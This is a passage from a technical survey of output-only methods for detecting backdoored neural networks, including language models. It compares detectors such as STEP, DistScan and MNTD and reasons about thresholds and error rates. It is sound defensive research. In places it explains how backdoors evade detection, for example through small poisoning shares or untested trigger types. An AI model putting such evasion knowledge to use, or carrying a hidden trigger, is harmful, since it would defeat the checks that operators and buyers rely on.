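| SCALE-UP | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
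| TeCo | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| STEP | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

STRIP did well on sounds added to the recording and much worse on triggers that transform all of it, because mixing destroys those triggers too. SCALE-UP did no better than guessing because the network adjusted every recording to a standard loudness before analysing it, which cancelled the scaling. On a different system without that step, SCALE-UP reached more than 0.98. A tester who can't see the preprocessing could therefore be reassured by a test that doesn't work. Cameras that adjust exposure automatically might cause the same problem for a tester who varies the lighting.

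TeCo's low scores are stranger. Reversing every answer would turn an AUC of 0.05 into 0.95, but a tester can't know to do this without examples of triggered recordings.

STEP, the method introduced in that paper, adds a second kind of check. Many audio triggers keep working when another voice covers them but fail easily when the recording conditions change. STEP therefore tests each input in 15 mixtures with other recordings and under 11 mild distortions, such as noise, echo or a change of speed. It records only whether the label flips each time, then compares the pattern of flips with that of known clean recordings. This takes 26 queries beyond the original one and requires only hard labels.

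When *STEP*'s threshold is set so that misses and false alarms are equally common, both average 4.5%. A car that receives 100 voice commands a day would reject four or five harmless ones. STEP also detected every recording on which the attack worked when triggered recordings were played over a loudspeaker in a meeting room and picked up by three phones. That test included no clean recordings, so it did not measure false alarms in a real room.

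Other input-level detectors differ mainly in what they measure. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) combines five measurements of each input. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) presents TRIM, which needs no clean images. TRIM picks out suspicious regions of an image, reconstructs some of them and checks whether the prediction changes. If it does, TRIM repairs the region and lets the image through.

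None of these detectors can clear a network before deployment, because the tester has no triggered input to give them. They also have to finish before the machine's next command is due. The stock-monitoring robot described earlier issues a command every 0.2 seconds, so a detector that makes 26 extra queries would leave about 7 milliseconds for each evaluation, unless the hardware can run them in parallel. These detectors also require feeding altered inputs to the network while it is working, which a sealed unit may not allow.

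### Comparing a suspect with reference models

In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a natural kind of input that doesn't belong to the task, so there is no patch to find. For example, a classifier of animals and vehicles might label all fruit as "horse". *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a consumer protection authority order a model from a training service, as an ordinary customer would, and compare it with models the authority has trained itself.

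The authority trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored models with the same data and settings as it ordered. It runs the suspect and the clean references on the same test images and measures how far apart their raw outputs z are:

distance = 1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (|z₁| |z₂|)

If one model returns (4, 2, 1) for an image and another returns (4, 1, 2), the distance between these outputs is 1 − 20/21, or about 0.05. The distance between two models is the spread of these distances over all the test images, and the suspect's score is its median distance from the clean models. The authority knows which of the 28 reference models have backdoors, so it can also use them to set the threshold.

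The comparison works because the backdoor has effects beyond its trigger. Berta and colleagues found that poisoned models often assigned many kinds of unfamiliar images to the poisoned class, not just the attacker's. They tested the method by treating each of the 28 models in turn as the suspect. With ordinary test images, it classified 26 of the 28 models correctly on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet. When they trained all the models to resist small adversarial changes, it classified all 28 correctly on both. It did less well on dog breeds (20 of 28) and faces (21 of 28), compared with 14 for guessing.

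Existing detectors mostly failed on these models. K-Arm, which uses gradients to search for small triggers, did no better than chance on five of the six sets of models. Berta and colleagues turned SCALE-UP into a model-level detector by running it on clean images and combining the results, but even with the most favourable settings it classified at most 21 of 28 models correctly. By contrast, the comparison worked well when all ten classes had backdoors at once, a case in which AEVA would have no outlier to find.

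However, the version of the test that Berta and colleagues recommend requires access to the suspect network's weights, because it replaces the test images with artificial ones generated from that network. They prefer this version mainly because it holds up better against a provider who has prepared for the test. The version with ordinary test images needs only the network's raw outputs and one query per image.

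The greater obstacle is that the test needs the training data and the exact training recipe, which few suppliers of finished machines would hand over. Training the reference models takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model. A supplier could also fail the test merely by training for too short a time. MNTD, covered in the next section, also uses example models, but it trains a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their outputs. Universal Litmus Patterns, another method in the survey by Wang and colleagues, similarly feeds the suspect model a small set of optimised images and classifies its outputs.

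### Counting an object detector's candidate boxes

Vehicles and robots usually need to locate objects as well as identify them. An object detector (the network that does this, not a backdoor detector) first proposes many overlapping boxes, each with a class and a confidence. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine the boxes before this step.

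Their method, DistScan, rests on the observation that a clean network proposes each class about as often as the class occurred in its training data. Backdoor training distorts these proportions, even on images with no trigger. DistScan runs clean images through the network, discards boxes with a confidence below 0.0005, counts the rest by class, and compares the resulting proportions P with the training proportions Q:

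JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Suppose the training data contained 20% signs, 30% pedestrians and 50% cars. A network whose boxes are 22% signs, 29% pedestrians and 49% cars has a divergence of about 0.0003 (with natural logarithms). A network whose boxes are 50% signs, 20% pedestrians and 30% cars has a divergence of 0.05, and DistScan would flag it if the threshold lay between these two values.

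DistScan was right 97% of the time on average in tests on 288 networks, with triggers that made objects throughout the scene vanish, change class or appear from nowhere. Wang, Zhao and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on the same networks, so 97% is a best case. The mean AUC was 0.87 on 360 further networks with other attacks and designs. An older method, ODSCAN, classified all 288 of the first networks as clean. It has full access to the network, but it uses gradients to search for a single-colour patch that turns one class into another, and these backdoors didn't fit that description.

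DistScan makes no assumption about the trigger's shape, but it is sensitive to its settings. For Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, the tester has to use cropped images of single objects. With whole images, accuracy on one dataset fell from 96% to 68%. On another dataset, raising the confidence cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 had a similar effect.

The tester also needs the class counts of the training data and, above all, the raw boxes produced before suppression. A finished camera unit often returns only the boxes that remain after suppression, and usually only those with high confidence scores. DistScan is therefore better suited to a buyer who receives the object detector as software, or who can negotiate a diagnostic output, than to someone testing a sealed device.

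### Feeding a language model its own answers

A language model has no fixed list of classes for a tester to examine one by one. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests the model by sending it an ordinary message, feeding its reply back as the next message, and repeating this up to ten times. Hasan and Hossain expect the text to drift towards whatever the model learned in its last round of training, including the trigger. In one backdoored model, a chain that began with "Can you help me?" turned to the user's data by the third step and set off the backdoor at the sixth.

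Hasan and Hossain tried 20 opening messages on each of six backdoored models. The loop exposed five of the six models, through 23 of the 120 chains. Sending the same message ten times exposed only one model, with one message. The loop also raised two false alarms on a clean model, both because the conversation had turned to surveillance. Limiting the chains to four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still exposed the same five models, but Hasan and Hossain chose that limit after seeing the results.

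The high proportion of malicious examples made this test easier. They made up 80% of the data used to plant the backdoors, so the models' drift towards them is unsurprising. A careful attacker would use far fewer. The tester must also be able to recognise a malicious answer, which was simple here because the backdoors produced fixed labels such as "data breach".

Hasan and Hossain also describe two methods by other researchers. BAIT needs next-word probabilities and searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It adds each possible first word after many unrelated prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same words at unusually high probability. Its average AUC on 153 models was 0.98. ICLScan puts a few examples of a new trigger in the prompt, on the theory that a model with one backdoor learns a second more easily. It needs only 10 to 20 queries, but the tester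 has to know what type of output the attacker wants.

The loop applies fairly naturally to robots, because a controller's outputs already determine its next inputs. A tester can start a simulated machine from many ordinary situations, let it run, and watch for a collision or an unexplained stop. This test would still miss a backdoor whose trigger never arises in ordinary operation.

### From access to method

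The choice of test depends first on what the suspect model returns and what else the tester has. A tester who can only watch the finished machine move can't apply any of these methods directly and has to test the machine's behaviour as a whole. With more access, it makes sense to use both a model-level test before deployment and an input-level detector in service, provided that they don't both depend on the same kind of trigger.

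| What the tester receives | What else the tester needs | Method | Queries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for every class | Clean or synthetic images | B3D | Often millions | Looks for small patches |
| Hard labels | 40 clean images per class | AEVA | Hundreds of thousands per round | Large triggers, three or more targets in ten classes |
| Scores | Clean data for training example models | MNTD | See next section | See next section |
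| Raw outputs | Training data and exact recipe | Comparison with reference models | One per test image | Flags any departure from the recipe |
| Scores, while in service | Clean inputs to mix in | STRIP | 10 per input in the audio test | Triggers that mixing destroys |
| Hard labels, while in service | No clean data for the basic test | SCALE-UP | 5 per input in the audio test | Preprocessing can cancel the scaling |
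| Hard labels, while in service | Clean recordings | STEP (audio) | 26 per input | False alarms on everyday use |
| Raw candidate boxes | Clean images, class counts of the training data | DistScan | One per image | Finished devices often hide the boxes |
| Text | A way to recognise malicious answers | Output-to-input loop | Up to 200 per model | Triggers far from ordinary conversation |
| Weights as well as outputs | Clean images for Neural Cleanse, none for DeepInspect | Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect | Uses gradients | Unavailable with output-only access |

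## Building a detector from the outputs of example models

MNTD, a detector introduced by Xu and colleagues, treats backdoor detection as an ordinary problem of classifying neural networks. The tester trains thousands of small networks, called shadow models, for the same task as the suspect network, half of them clean and half with backdoors. The tester then records how each shadow model responds to the same ten inputs, and a meta-classifier learns from these responses to tell the two groups apart. Researchers had already used this approach to infer other hidden facts about a network, such as its design or whether a particular record was in its training data.

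The tester needs the suspect network's scores for every class and a small set of clean data for the same task. MNTD does not search for the trigger, so when it flags a network as backdoored, the tester has no trigger to check.

### Training the shadow models

Clean shadow models are easier to make than backdoored ones. The tester trains the same network design on the same clean data many times, each time from different random starting weights.

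For the other half, the tester has to choose triggers without knowing the attacker's. Xu and colleagues' solution, which they call jumbo learning, is to draw a different backdoor at random for every shadow model. Each draw fixes the mask m, the pattern t and the transparency a from the trigger formula given earlier, along with the target label and the share of the data to poison. For images, the draws work like this:

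- In 80% of cases the mask is a square of between 2 by 2 and 5 by 5 pixels at a random place. In the other 20% it covers the whole image.
- Each pixel of the pattern gets a random value between 0 and 1.
- A square is opaque in a quarter of cases and otherwise has a transparency between 0.5 and 0.8. A trigger that covers the whole image is always faint.
- Every class is equally likely to be the target label.
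- The poisoned share is between 5% and 50%.

With 1,000 clean images and a poisoned share of 10%, for example, the tester copies 100 images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the target label, and trains a shadow model on all 1,100. The next shadow model gets a new trigger, target label and share. A small trigger takes up 0.05 to 0.2 seconds of a sound recording, one to five hours of electricity readings, or one or two random words in a sentence.

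A meta-classifier trained on thousands of different triggers has to rely on effects that many backdoors share, whereas one trained on a single trigger could succeed by recognising that trigger's effects alone. However, the triggers sampled for image models are only squares and faint overlays, and each backdoor has a single target label. Xu and colleagues suggest adding new types of trigger to the sample as they appear, but that helps only after someone has discovered them.

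### From ten responses to one score

Write f_i for a shadow model and x_1 to x_k for the queries. The tester joins the model's outputs end to end into one list of numbers:

R_i = [f_i(x_1), f_i(x_2), ..., f_i(x_k)]

For a network with c classes, k queries produce a list of c × k numbers, so ten queries to a ten-class network give 100 numbers. This list is the meta-classifier's only input. The meta-classifier is a small two-layer network that outputs a single number, which should be high for backdoored networks and low for clean ones.

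Training adjusts the meta-classifier's weights θ to

minimise over θ: Σ L(META(R_i; θ), b_i)

where the sum runs over all shadow models and b_i is 1 for a backdoored one and 0 for a clean one. L is the cross-entropy loss. If the meta-classifier gives a shadow model a 90% probability of having a backdoor, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, if that is correct, and −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, if the model is clean. To judge a suspect network, the tester sends it the same queries, joins its outputs in the same order and reads off the score.

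### Tuning the queries

Random queries work only moderately well, because clean and backdoored networks respond alike to most inputs. MNTD therefore adjusts the queries at the same time as the meta-classifier:

minimise over θ and x_1, ..., x_k: Σ L(META(R_i; θ), b_i)

The queries start as random noise and are then tuned. As a toy example, suppose a query is a single pixel of brightness x, a clean network gives "stop" a score of 0.5 + 0.1x, and a backdoored one gives it 0.5 + 0.3x. At x = 0 both return 0.5, so no meta-classifier could tell them apart. The gap is 0.2x, so tuning widens it by making the pixel brighter, and at x = 1 the scores are 0.6 and 0.8.

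Real queries have hundreds or thousands of pixels, and the tester finds the right direction for all of them at once with the chain rule. For one shadow model and one query, the gradient is

∂L/∂x_j = ∂L/∂META × ∂META/∂f_i(x_j) × ∂f_i(x_j)/∂x_j

The last factor measures how the shadow model's outputs change when the query changes slightly. Calculating it requires the shadow model's weights, which the tester has because they trained the model. The tester tunes the queries without using the suspect network, and then only has to send it the fixed queries and record the scores.

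Without tuned queries, the AUC fell by up to 30%, depending on the task. On handwritten digits, the tuned queries contained small local patterns, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the small triggers in most of the shadow models. They found that the number of queries mattered little and kept it at ten.

The tuned queries are synthetic, and the formula doesn't require them to be realistic. A tester with a digital connection to the network can send them unchanged, but if the tester has to show them to a camera, the lens, lighting and automatic exposure will change the pixel values, and the meta-classifier wasn't trained on responses to the changed versions. So although MNTD is output-only in the sense that it doesn't need the suspect network's weights, it does need direct control of the network's input.

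Words can't be changed gradually, so for film reviews Xu and colleagues tuned the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network and fed these in directly. This requires access to the suspect network's first layer, so their film-review result is not strictly output-only.

### Fourteen hours of preparation

Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models for each of their main tasks. For handwritten digits, each model took about 12 seconds on one graphics card and the meta-classifier took another 125 seconds:

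4,096 × 12 + 125 = 49,277 seconds, or about 14 hours

After this preparation, MNTD took 2.6 milliseconds to check one suspect network. Neural Cleanse took 57 seconds per network on the same task but needed no such preparation, so MNTD takes less time overall only when there are more than about 860 networks to check. A repository that screens every uploaded model might check that many for one task, but a factory with one suspect camera will not. The preparation also can't be reused for a different task, because a meta-classifier trained on digit networks doesn't work on road-sign networks.

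The tester can save time by training fewer shadow models. Xu and colleagues still had good results with 128 clean and 128 backdoored models, which would take about 51 minutes to train. These times are for a very small network, and larger networks take far longer.

### Results on five tasks

To test the method, Xu and colleagues gave the attacker half of each training set and the tester a different 2%, which for CIFAR-10 is 25,000 and 1,000 images. The attacker trained 256 backdoored networks with patch triggers and 256 with blended ones, except for film reviews, where the only possible triggers were inserted words. Another 256 networks were clean. The tester's shadow models used none of the attacker's exact backdoor settings.

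With so little data, the shadow models were poor at their own task. On CIFAR-10, clean shadow models got 39% of images right, against 61% for the attacker's clean networks. On spoken commands the figures were 66% and 83%. MNTD could nevertheless tell the attacker's clean and backdoored networks apart, which means that a tester doesn't have to be able to build a good network in order to check one. These are the AUCs:

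| Task | Trigger | MNTD | MNTD with clean shadow models only | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Patch | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| | Blend | 1.00 | 0.50 or less | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Patch | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| | Blend | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Spoken commands | Patch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| | Blend | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Electricity use | Patch | 0.98 | 0.94 | – |
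| | Blend | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Film reviews | Inserted words | 0.89 | 0.50 or less | – |

MNTD's average is 0.97. Neural Cleanse has no results for the last two tasks because they have only two classes, too few for one to be an outlier.

The electricity task is the closest of the five to a physical system. The data are half-hourly smart-meter readings from 4,710 Irish homes and small businesses, and the network uses many weeks of readings to classify each customer as a household or a business. It returns a single number per query, so ten queries give the meta-classifier only ten features, and these were enough for AUCs of 0.98 and 1.00. This is encouraging for other sensor records, such as vibration or pressure logs from industrial equipment. But the meter network only labels finished records, and Xu and colleagues did not test any network that controls a machine.

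Neural Cleanse barely beat guessing on CIFAR-10 here, but it classified 95% of CIFAR-10 networks correctly in the tests by Dong and colleagues described earlier. The two groups built their own test networks, and a detector can look excellent on one collection and useless on another, so comparisons between detectors generally call for caution.

The same caution applies to MNTD's own scores, because the attacker's triggers in this table follow the same formula as the tester's, and the poisoned shares come from the same 5% to 50% range. The scores therefore show how well MNTD works when the tester has correctly guessed the attacker's general method.

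### Backdoors unlike the examples

Xu and colleagues next tried backdoors that jumbo learning had not covered, without retraining the meta-classifier. They also tried replacing the tester's clean data with similar data from another source, which did mean training new shadow models. The AUCs were:

| Difference from the main test | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
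| Five larger trigger shapes, such as a heart or a watermark | 0.97–1.00 | 0.89–0.98 | – |
| Trigger in several separate places | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| All-to-all backdoor | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Backdoor added to a finished network by changing its weights | 1.00 | 0.99 | – |
| Backdoor that stays dormant until the user retrains the network | 0.99 | 0.93 | – |
| Clean data from another source, patch trigger | 0.99 | 0.83 | – |
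| Clean data from another source, blended trigger | 1.00 | 0.94 | – |

The all-to-all result is notable because every shadow model had a single target label. Neural Cleanse, which looks for one unusual class, scored 0.51 on digits and 0.52 on CIFAR-10. The dormant backdoor is also a fair test, since other researchers published that attack after Xu and colleagues first proposed MNTD.

The lowest score in the table comes from changing the data. Xu and colleagues replaced CIFAR-10 with ten classes from another image collection, using rockets and camels because it had no aeroplanes or horses. The AUC for patch triggers fell from 0.92 to 0.83. A tester who photographs road signs in one country to check a classifier trained in another would probably see a similar drop in AUC.

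Xu and colleagues ran a harder test on unfamiliar network designs, using six well-known designs and a task with two classes, cats and dogs. For each design in turn, they trained shadow models of only the other five, then examined 16 clean and 16 backdoored networks of the design they had left out. The AUCs were 0.81 for ResNet-18, 0.82 for DenseNet-169, 0.84 for ResNet-50, 0.86 for GoogLeNet, 0.88 for MobileNet and 0.90 for DenseNet-121.

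With only 16 networks of each kind, an AUC of 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the differences between the six designs may be due to chance.

The tester in this experiment had 10% of the training data instead of 2%, but far fewer shadow models than in the main tests. There were 64 for each of the five designs, or 320 in total, though the paper gives the total as 640. Xu and colleagues expect that more shadow models would raise the scores. These results are probably the paper's most relevant for someone testing a sealed device, because the supplier may not disclose the network's design. Xu and colleagues suggest that the tester could first try to infer the design from the network's outputs.

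### Training on clean networks alone

If the tester had to train only clean shadow models, there would be no need to guess at triggers. The meta-classifier would learn what clean networks look like and flag anything else. Xu and colleagues tried this one-class version with the objective

minimise over θ, ρ and x_1, ..., x_k: ½‖θ‖² + (1/ν)(1/m) Σ max(0, ρ − META(R_i; θ)) − ρ

Here the meta-classifier's score measures how normal a network looks, and ρ is the score that a clean network should reach. The first term keeps the weights small, the middle term penalises each of the m clean shadow models that scores below ρ, and the final −ρ pushes ρ as high as possible. The constant ν sets how large the penalties are.

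The one-class version gave erratic results. It was nearly as good as the full version on electricity data, but on handwritten digits its AUC was 0.97 for all-to-all backdoors and 0.50 or less for blends. Xu and colleagues left explaining this to future work, although their experiments contain some clues.

Tuning on clean digit networks alone produced queries that looked like ordinary digits, presumably because the objective rewards inputs on which clean networks agree. But backdoored networks also behave normally on ordinary digits, and without backdoored examples, nothing in the tuning favoured inputs on which the two kinds of network differ. The objective does not even penalise a score that is high for every network.

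The one-class detector may also make errors because the shadow models are trained on less data than the attacker's networks. Suppose that clean shadow models give the correct digit a score between 0.80 and 0.90. A clean network trained on 25 times as much data gives it 0.99, and a backdoored one, whose second task slightly lowers the score, gives it 0.92. The backdoored network is closer to the shadow models, so the detector rates the clean one as more suspicious. If this happens often, the AUC falls below 0.5. In the full version, the clean and backdoored shadow models are trained on the same small dataset, so the meta-classifier can learn to ignore the dataset's effects.

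This can't be the whole explanation, though. The one-class version did badly on digits, where the shadow models were only three percentage points less accurate than the attacker's networks, but did well on electricity data, where the difference in quality was much larger.

### Newer comparisons

MNTD has done much worse in other researchers' tests. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from five image datasets and eight attacks, several of them newer than MNTD. Some of these attacks warp the image slightly or give every image its own trigger. The benchmark had 160 clean and 160 backdoored networks for each dataset and type of backdoor. MNTD classified an average of 58.1% of them correctly when the backdoor had a single target, and 23.8% when it was all-to-all.

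The second figure is hard to reconcile with the AUCs of 0.99 and 1.00 that Xu and colleagues had measured for all-to-all backdoors. It is also odd in itself. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored networks, accuracy is

½ × (true-positive rate + 1 − false-positive rate)

and a detector that can't tell the two groups apart gets about 50% wherever it sets its threshold. To get 23.8%, MNTD would have had to flag clean networks far more often than backdoored ones, with a difference of 52 percentage points between the two rates. Neural Cleanse got 23.1% in the same test, though it should simply be blind to these backdoors. Something in the way the benchmark was set up or scored may therefore have lowered several detectors' results at once. The 58.1% for single-target backdoors doesn't have this problem, and it is little better than guessing.

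Mirzaei and colleagues conclude that meta-classifiers do well on known attacks but fail to generalise to new ones. Their own method, TRODO, scored 90.7% and 87.5% on the same two groups, but it requires gradients from the suspect network, so a tester who has only outputs can't use it.

*DeBackdoor*, the trigger search by simulated annealing described earlier, works from outputs alone. Its developers, Popovic and colleagues, tested it on models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition whose networks have patch and blended triggers, the same two families as in jumbo learning. DeBackdoor outscored MNTD and all 39 competition entries. They attribute MNTD's lower score to its synthetic shadow models, which did not resemble the networks the organisers had backdoored.

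The best competition entry supports this explanation. It was also a classifier trained on example networks, although it used their weights instead of their outputs. The organisers supplied 1,000 clean and backdoored networks as examples. This approach worked well, presumably because the examples came from the same source as the networks to be judged. A tester facing an unknown supplier doesn't have such a collection and has to create one.

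Popovic and colleagues also object that many developers lack the data, computing power or expertise to train alternative versions of a model they have bought. Their search takes about a minute per class for a CIFAR-10 network with a patch trigger, or 11 minutes for all ten classes. For a single suspect network, this is clearly more practical than training thousands of shadow models, as long as the search covers that type of trigger.

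MNTD has also been tested in two settings that Xu and colleagues did not consider. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) reports that the meta-classifier released with MNTD reached at most 62% accuracy on 100 networks whose backdoors arose during quantization, which rounds a network's weights so that it fits on a cheap chip. In *TrojanDec* (2025), MNTD's detection accuracy was between 50.5% and 55.7% on encoders, which are networks trained on unlabelled images to turn a picture into a list of numbers that other networks can use. Both settings are relevant to cyber-physical systems because embedded devices often run quantized networks and many vision systems are built on a ready-made encoder.

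### Fewer shadow models

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unseen*, kept MNTD's basic plan but reduced the number of shadow models to about 20. Their detector, BPROM, reuses a fixed classifier for a new task. The tester shrinks each image of the new task, surrounds it with a frame of adjustable pixels, and tunes the frame to make the classifier's labels match the new classes. This works less well if the classifier has a backdoor, apparently because the backdoor's target class borders on all the others and distorts the boundaries between them. In their tests on backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers, accuracy on the new task was 33% with one target class, 24% with two and 23% with three.

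BPROM works in four steps:

1. Train ten clean and ten backdoored shadow models on a small clean dataset.
2. Tune a frame for each of them, using gradients.
3. Send framed images through each shadow model, join the scores into one list, and train a meta-classifier on the lists.
4. Tune a frame for the suspect network by trial and error, since its gradients aren't available, and give its scores to the meta-classifier.

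BPROM's shadow models contained only BadNets-type backdoors, but its AUC still averaged 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on German traffic signs across eight attacks, including ones that warp the image or vary the trigger from image to image. Its reported advantage over MNTD isn't based on a direct comparison, because the paper's MNTD figures match those Xu and colleagues had published for different networks.

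Preparing 20 ResNet-18 shadow models took 4.8 hours, or about 14 minutes each including the frames. At that rate, 4,096 models would take 41 days, which suggests roughly how long MNTD's full recipe would take for a network of realistic size. However, BPROM needs more than ten queries per suspect model, because the tester has to tune a new frame for each one by querying it repeatedly.

BPROM also misses some backdoors. Huang, Chen and colleagues report that it struggles with all-to-all backdoors, which MNTD handled well in its original tests. In one series of tests with blended triggers on CIFAR-10, BPROM's AUC fell from 1.00 when 20% of the training data was poisoned to 0.93 at 10% and 0.61 at 5%, although the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time at 5%. An attacker who poisons only a small share of the data may therefore escape detection. MNTD's main tests went no lower than 5%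 either.

### Where MNTD stands now

Recent papers often leave MNTD out of their comparisons. Berta and colleagues do not include it among their baselines, and they criticise other meta-classifiers for needing more than 1,000 example models, while their own comparison needs 28. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) compares its method, MIST, with Neural Cleanse and two other detectors that use the network's internals. MIST is for a buyer who has a trusted earlier version of the network and wants to check the version produced by further training.

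The fastest new methods also need more than outputs. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HTell, a detector that feeds random numbers directly into a network's last layers, known as its head. A clean network's responses should be spread fairly evenly over the classes, while those of a backdoored network tend to concentrate on the attacker's target class. On 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean networks, HTell found 99.0% of the backdoors and falsely flagged 2.1% of the clean networks, taking about 13 milliseconds per network. It needs no images, but it does need direct access to the head, which isn't possible with a sealed device or an online service. The paper's comparison of seven detectors does not include MNTD.

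HTell still depends on example models, although it doesn't train a meta-classifier. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to choose the kind of random numbers, the statistic and the threshold for each network design.

MNTD is therefore no longer the leading method, although its original results were good and no one seems to have shown that they were wrong. It remains a reasonable choice for a tester who receives scores, can send arbitrary inputs, knows the network's design, and has many networks to check for the same task. Such a tester can also improve on the 2019 method by adding newer triggers and smaller fractions of poisoned training data to the random draw. A sensible test of whether the detector generalises is to leave one family of triggers out of the shadow models and measure the AUC on networks that contain it.

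## Measuring a detector's errors

A published benchmark describes how a detector ranked hundreds of networks, but a tester deciding whether to install a particular network has only that network's suspicion score. To interpret the score using the benchmark, the tester needs a threshold, the false positive and false negative rates at that threshold, and an estimate of how common backdoors are. The tester also needs some reason to think that the benchmark's backdoors resemble the one an attacker would use.

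### Setting the threshold

AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at the threshold an operator uses. Suppose detectors A and B each examine 100 clean and 100 backdoored networks. A scores 80 of the backdoored networks above every clean one and scatters the other 20 at random among the clean ones. B scores 80 of the clean networks below every backdoored one and scatters the other 20 at random among the backdoored ones. Both have an AUC of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

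| Detector | Backdoored networks caught, allowing 4 false alarms | Caught, allowing 20 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A | about 81 | about 84 |
| B | about 20 | 100 |

A repository that screens thousands of uploads would want A. The buyer of a single braking system might prefer B, because a false alarm means one more inspection.

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. If π is the share of networks with a backdoor, the expected cost per network is

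π × (miss rate) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − π) × (false-positive rate) × (cost of a false alarm)

If π is 1% and a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, raising the miss rate by one percentage point adds about as much expected harm as raising the false-alarm rate by ten points.

Researchers usually choose a threshold by a simpler rule. Berta and colleagues, for example, maximise Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, over their reference models. This weights the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equally, which at π = 1% is right only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

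Another common target is F1, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct flags, false alarms and misses. F1 depends heavily on the share of networks that have backdoors. A detector that catches 96% of backdoored networks and flags 4% of clean ones has an F1 of 0.96 if half the networks have backdoors, but 0.32 if only 1% do. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tuned the thresholds of its detector, DFBScanner, for the best F1 on 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks, a set with so few clean networks that false alarms have little effect on F1.

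The most transparent rule for setting a detector's threshold uses only clean examples. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a detector that checks each input to a language model and sets its threshold at the score that only 5% of 100 harmless inputs exceed. In each test, it falsely flagged 5% to 8% of 100 other harmless inputs, which is within sampling error of the 5% target, and caught at least 99% of triggered inputs.

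For a model-level detector, each additional clean example is another trained network. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which detects backdoors in language models from their weights, sets its threshold at the highest score among clean models held back for this purpose. It had only one such model for the Qwen family.

A threshold chosen for one kind of network may also work poorly on another. Yu, Fang and colleagues found that the fixed thresholds of Neural Cleanse and two other detectors were no longer optimal when the network design or dataset changed, so they retuned them for each combination. *HalluProbe* (2026) reports more stable thresholds for models that take both images and text. The best thresholds for two attacks on three such models all lay between 0.018 and 0.026, and using a threshold from another attack or model changed the accuracy only slightly.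 Someone testing a sealed device of unknown design needs this stability because they have no similar networks to tune the threshold on.

### What a flag or a pass means

Suppose 10,000 networks await approval and 1% of them have backdoors. A detector catches 96% of the backdoored networks and falsely flags 4% of the clean ones:

| Verdict | Backdoored | Clean | Share with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
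| Flagged | 96 | 396 | 19.5% |
| Passed | 4 | 9,504 | 0.04% |

About four out of five flagged networks are clean, so a flag is a reason to investigate, not proof that the supplier did something wrong. A pass lowers the probability that a network is backdoored from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,400.

The 1% is an assumption, since no one knows how common backdoors are in networks on sale. Odds make the calculation easy to redo for another figure. A flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 96/4 = 24. A pass multiplies them by the miss rate divided by the share of clean networks that pass, which is 4/96 = 1/24. If one network in 1,000 has a backdoor, a flag raises the risk to only 2.3%. If one in ten does, a flag raises the risk to 73%, and a pass lowers it to 0.46%.

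Detectors that return a probability need the same correction. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* that cross-entropy, unlike AUC, also measures calibration. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the networks to which it assigns a 90% probability have backdoors. But if it was calibrated on a benchmark in which half the networks have backdoors, its probabilities are correct only for that proportion. An output of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 on that benchmark, but to odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%, where only 1% of networks have backdoors.

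These figures hold only if the detector catches 96% of the backdoors that attackers actually use. If it catches none of them, the test provides no protection: all 100 backdoored networks pass along with the 9,504 clean ones, and the risk after a pass is 1.04%.

Attackers may also use a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar methods. If the detector cannot detect one backdoor in ten and catches 96% of the rest, the risk after a pass is 0.14%, more than three times the figure in the table. Raising the detection rate for familiar backdoors from 96% to 100% would only reduce this risk to about 0.11%. At that stage, the tester gains more by covering another type of attack than by improving detection of the familiar ones.

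### How many test models are enough

A detector that misses nothing in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If its true miss rate is q, the chance that it misses none of n backdoored networks is (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance is at least 5% as long as q is no more than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

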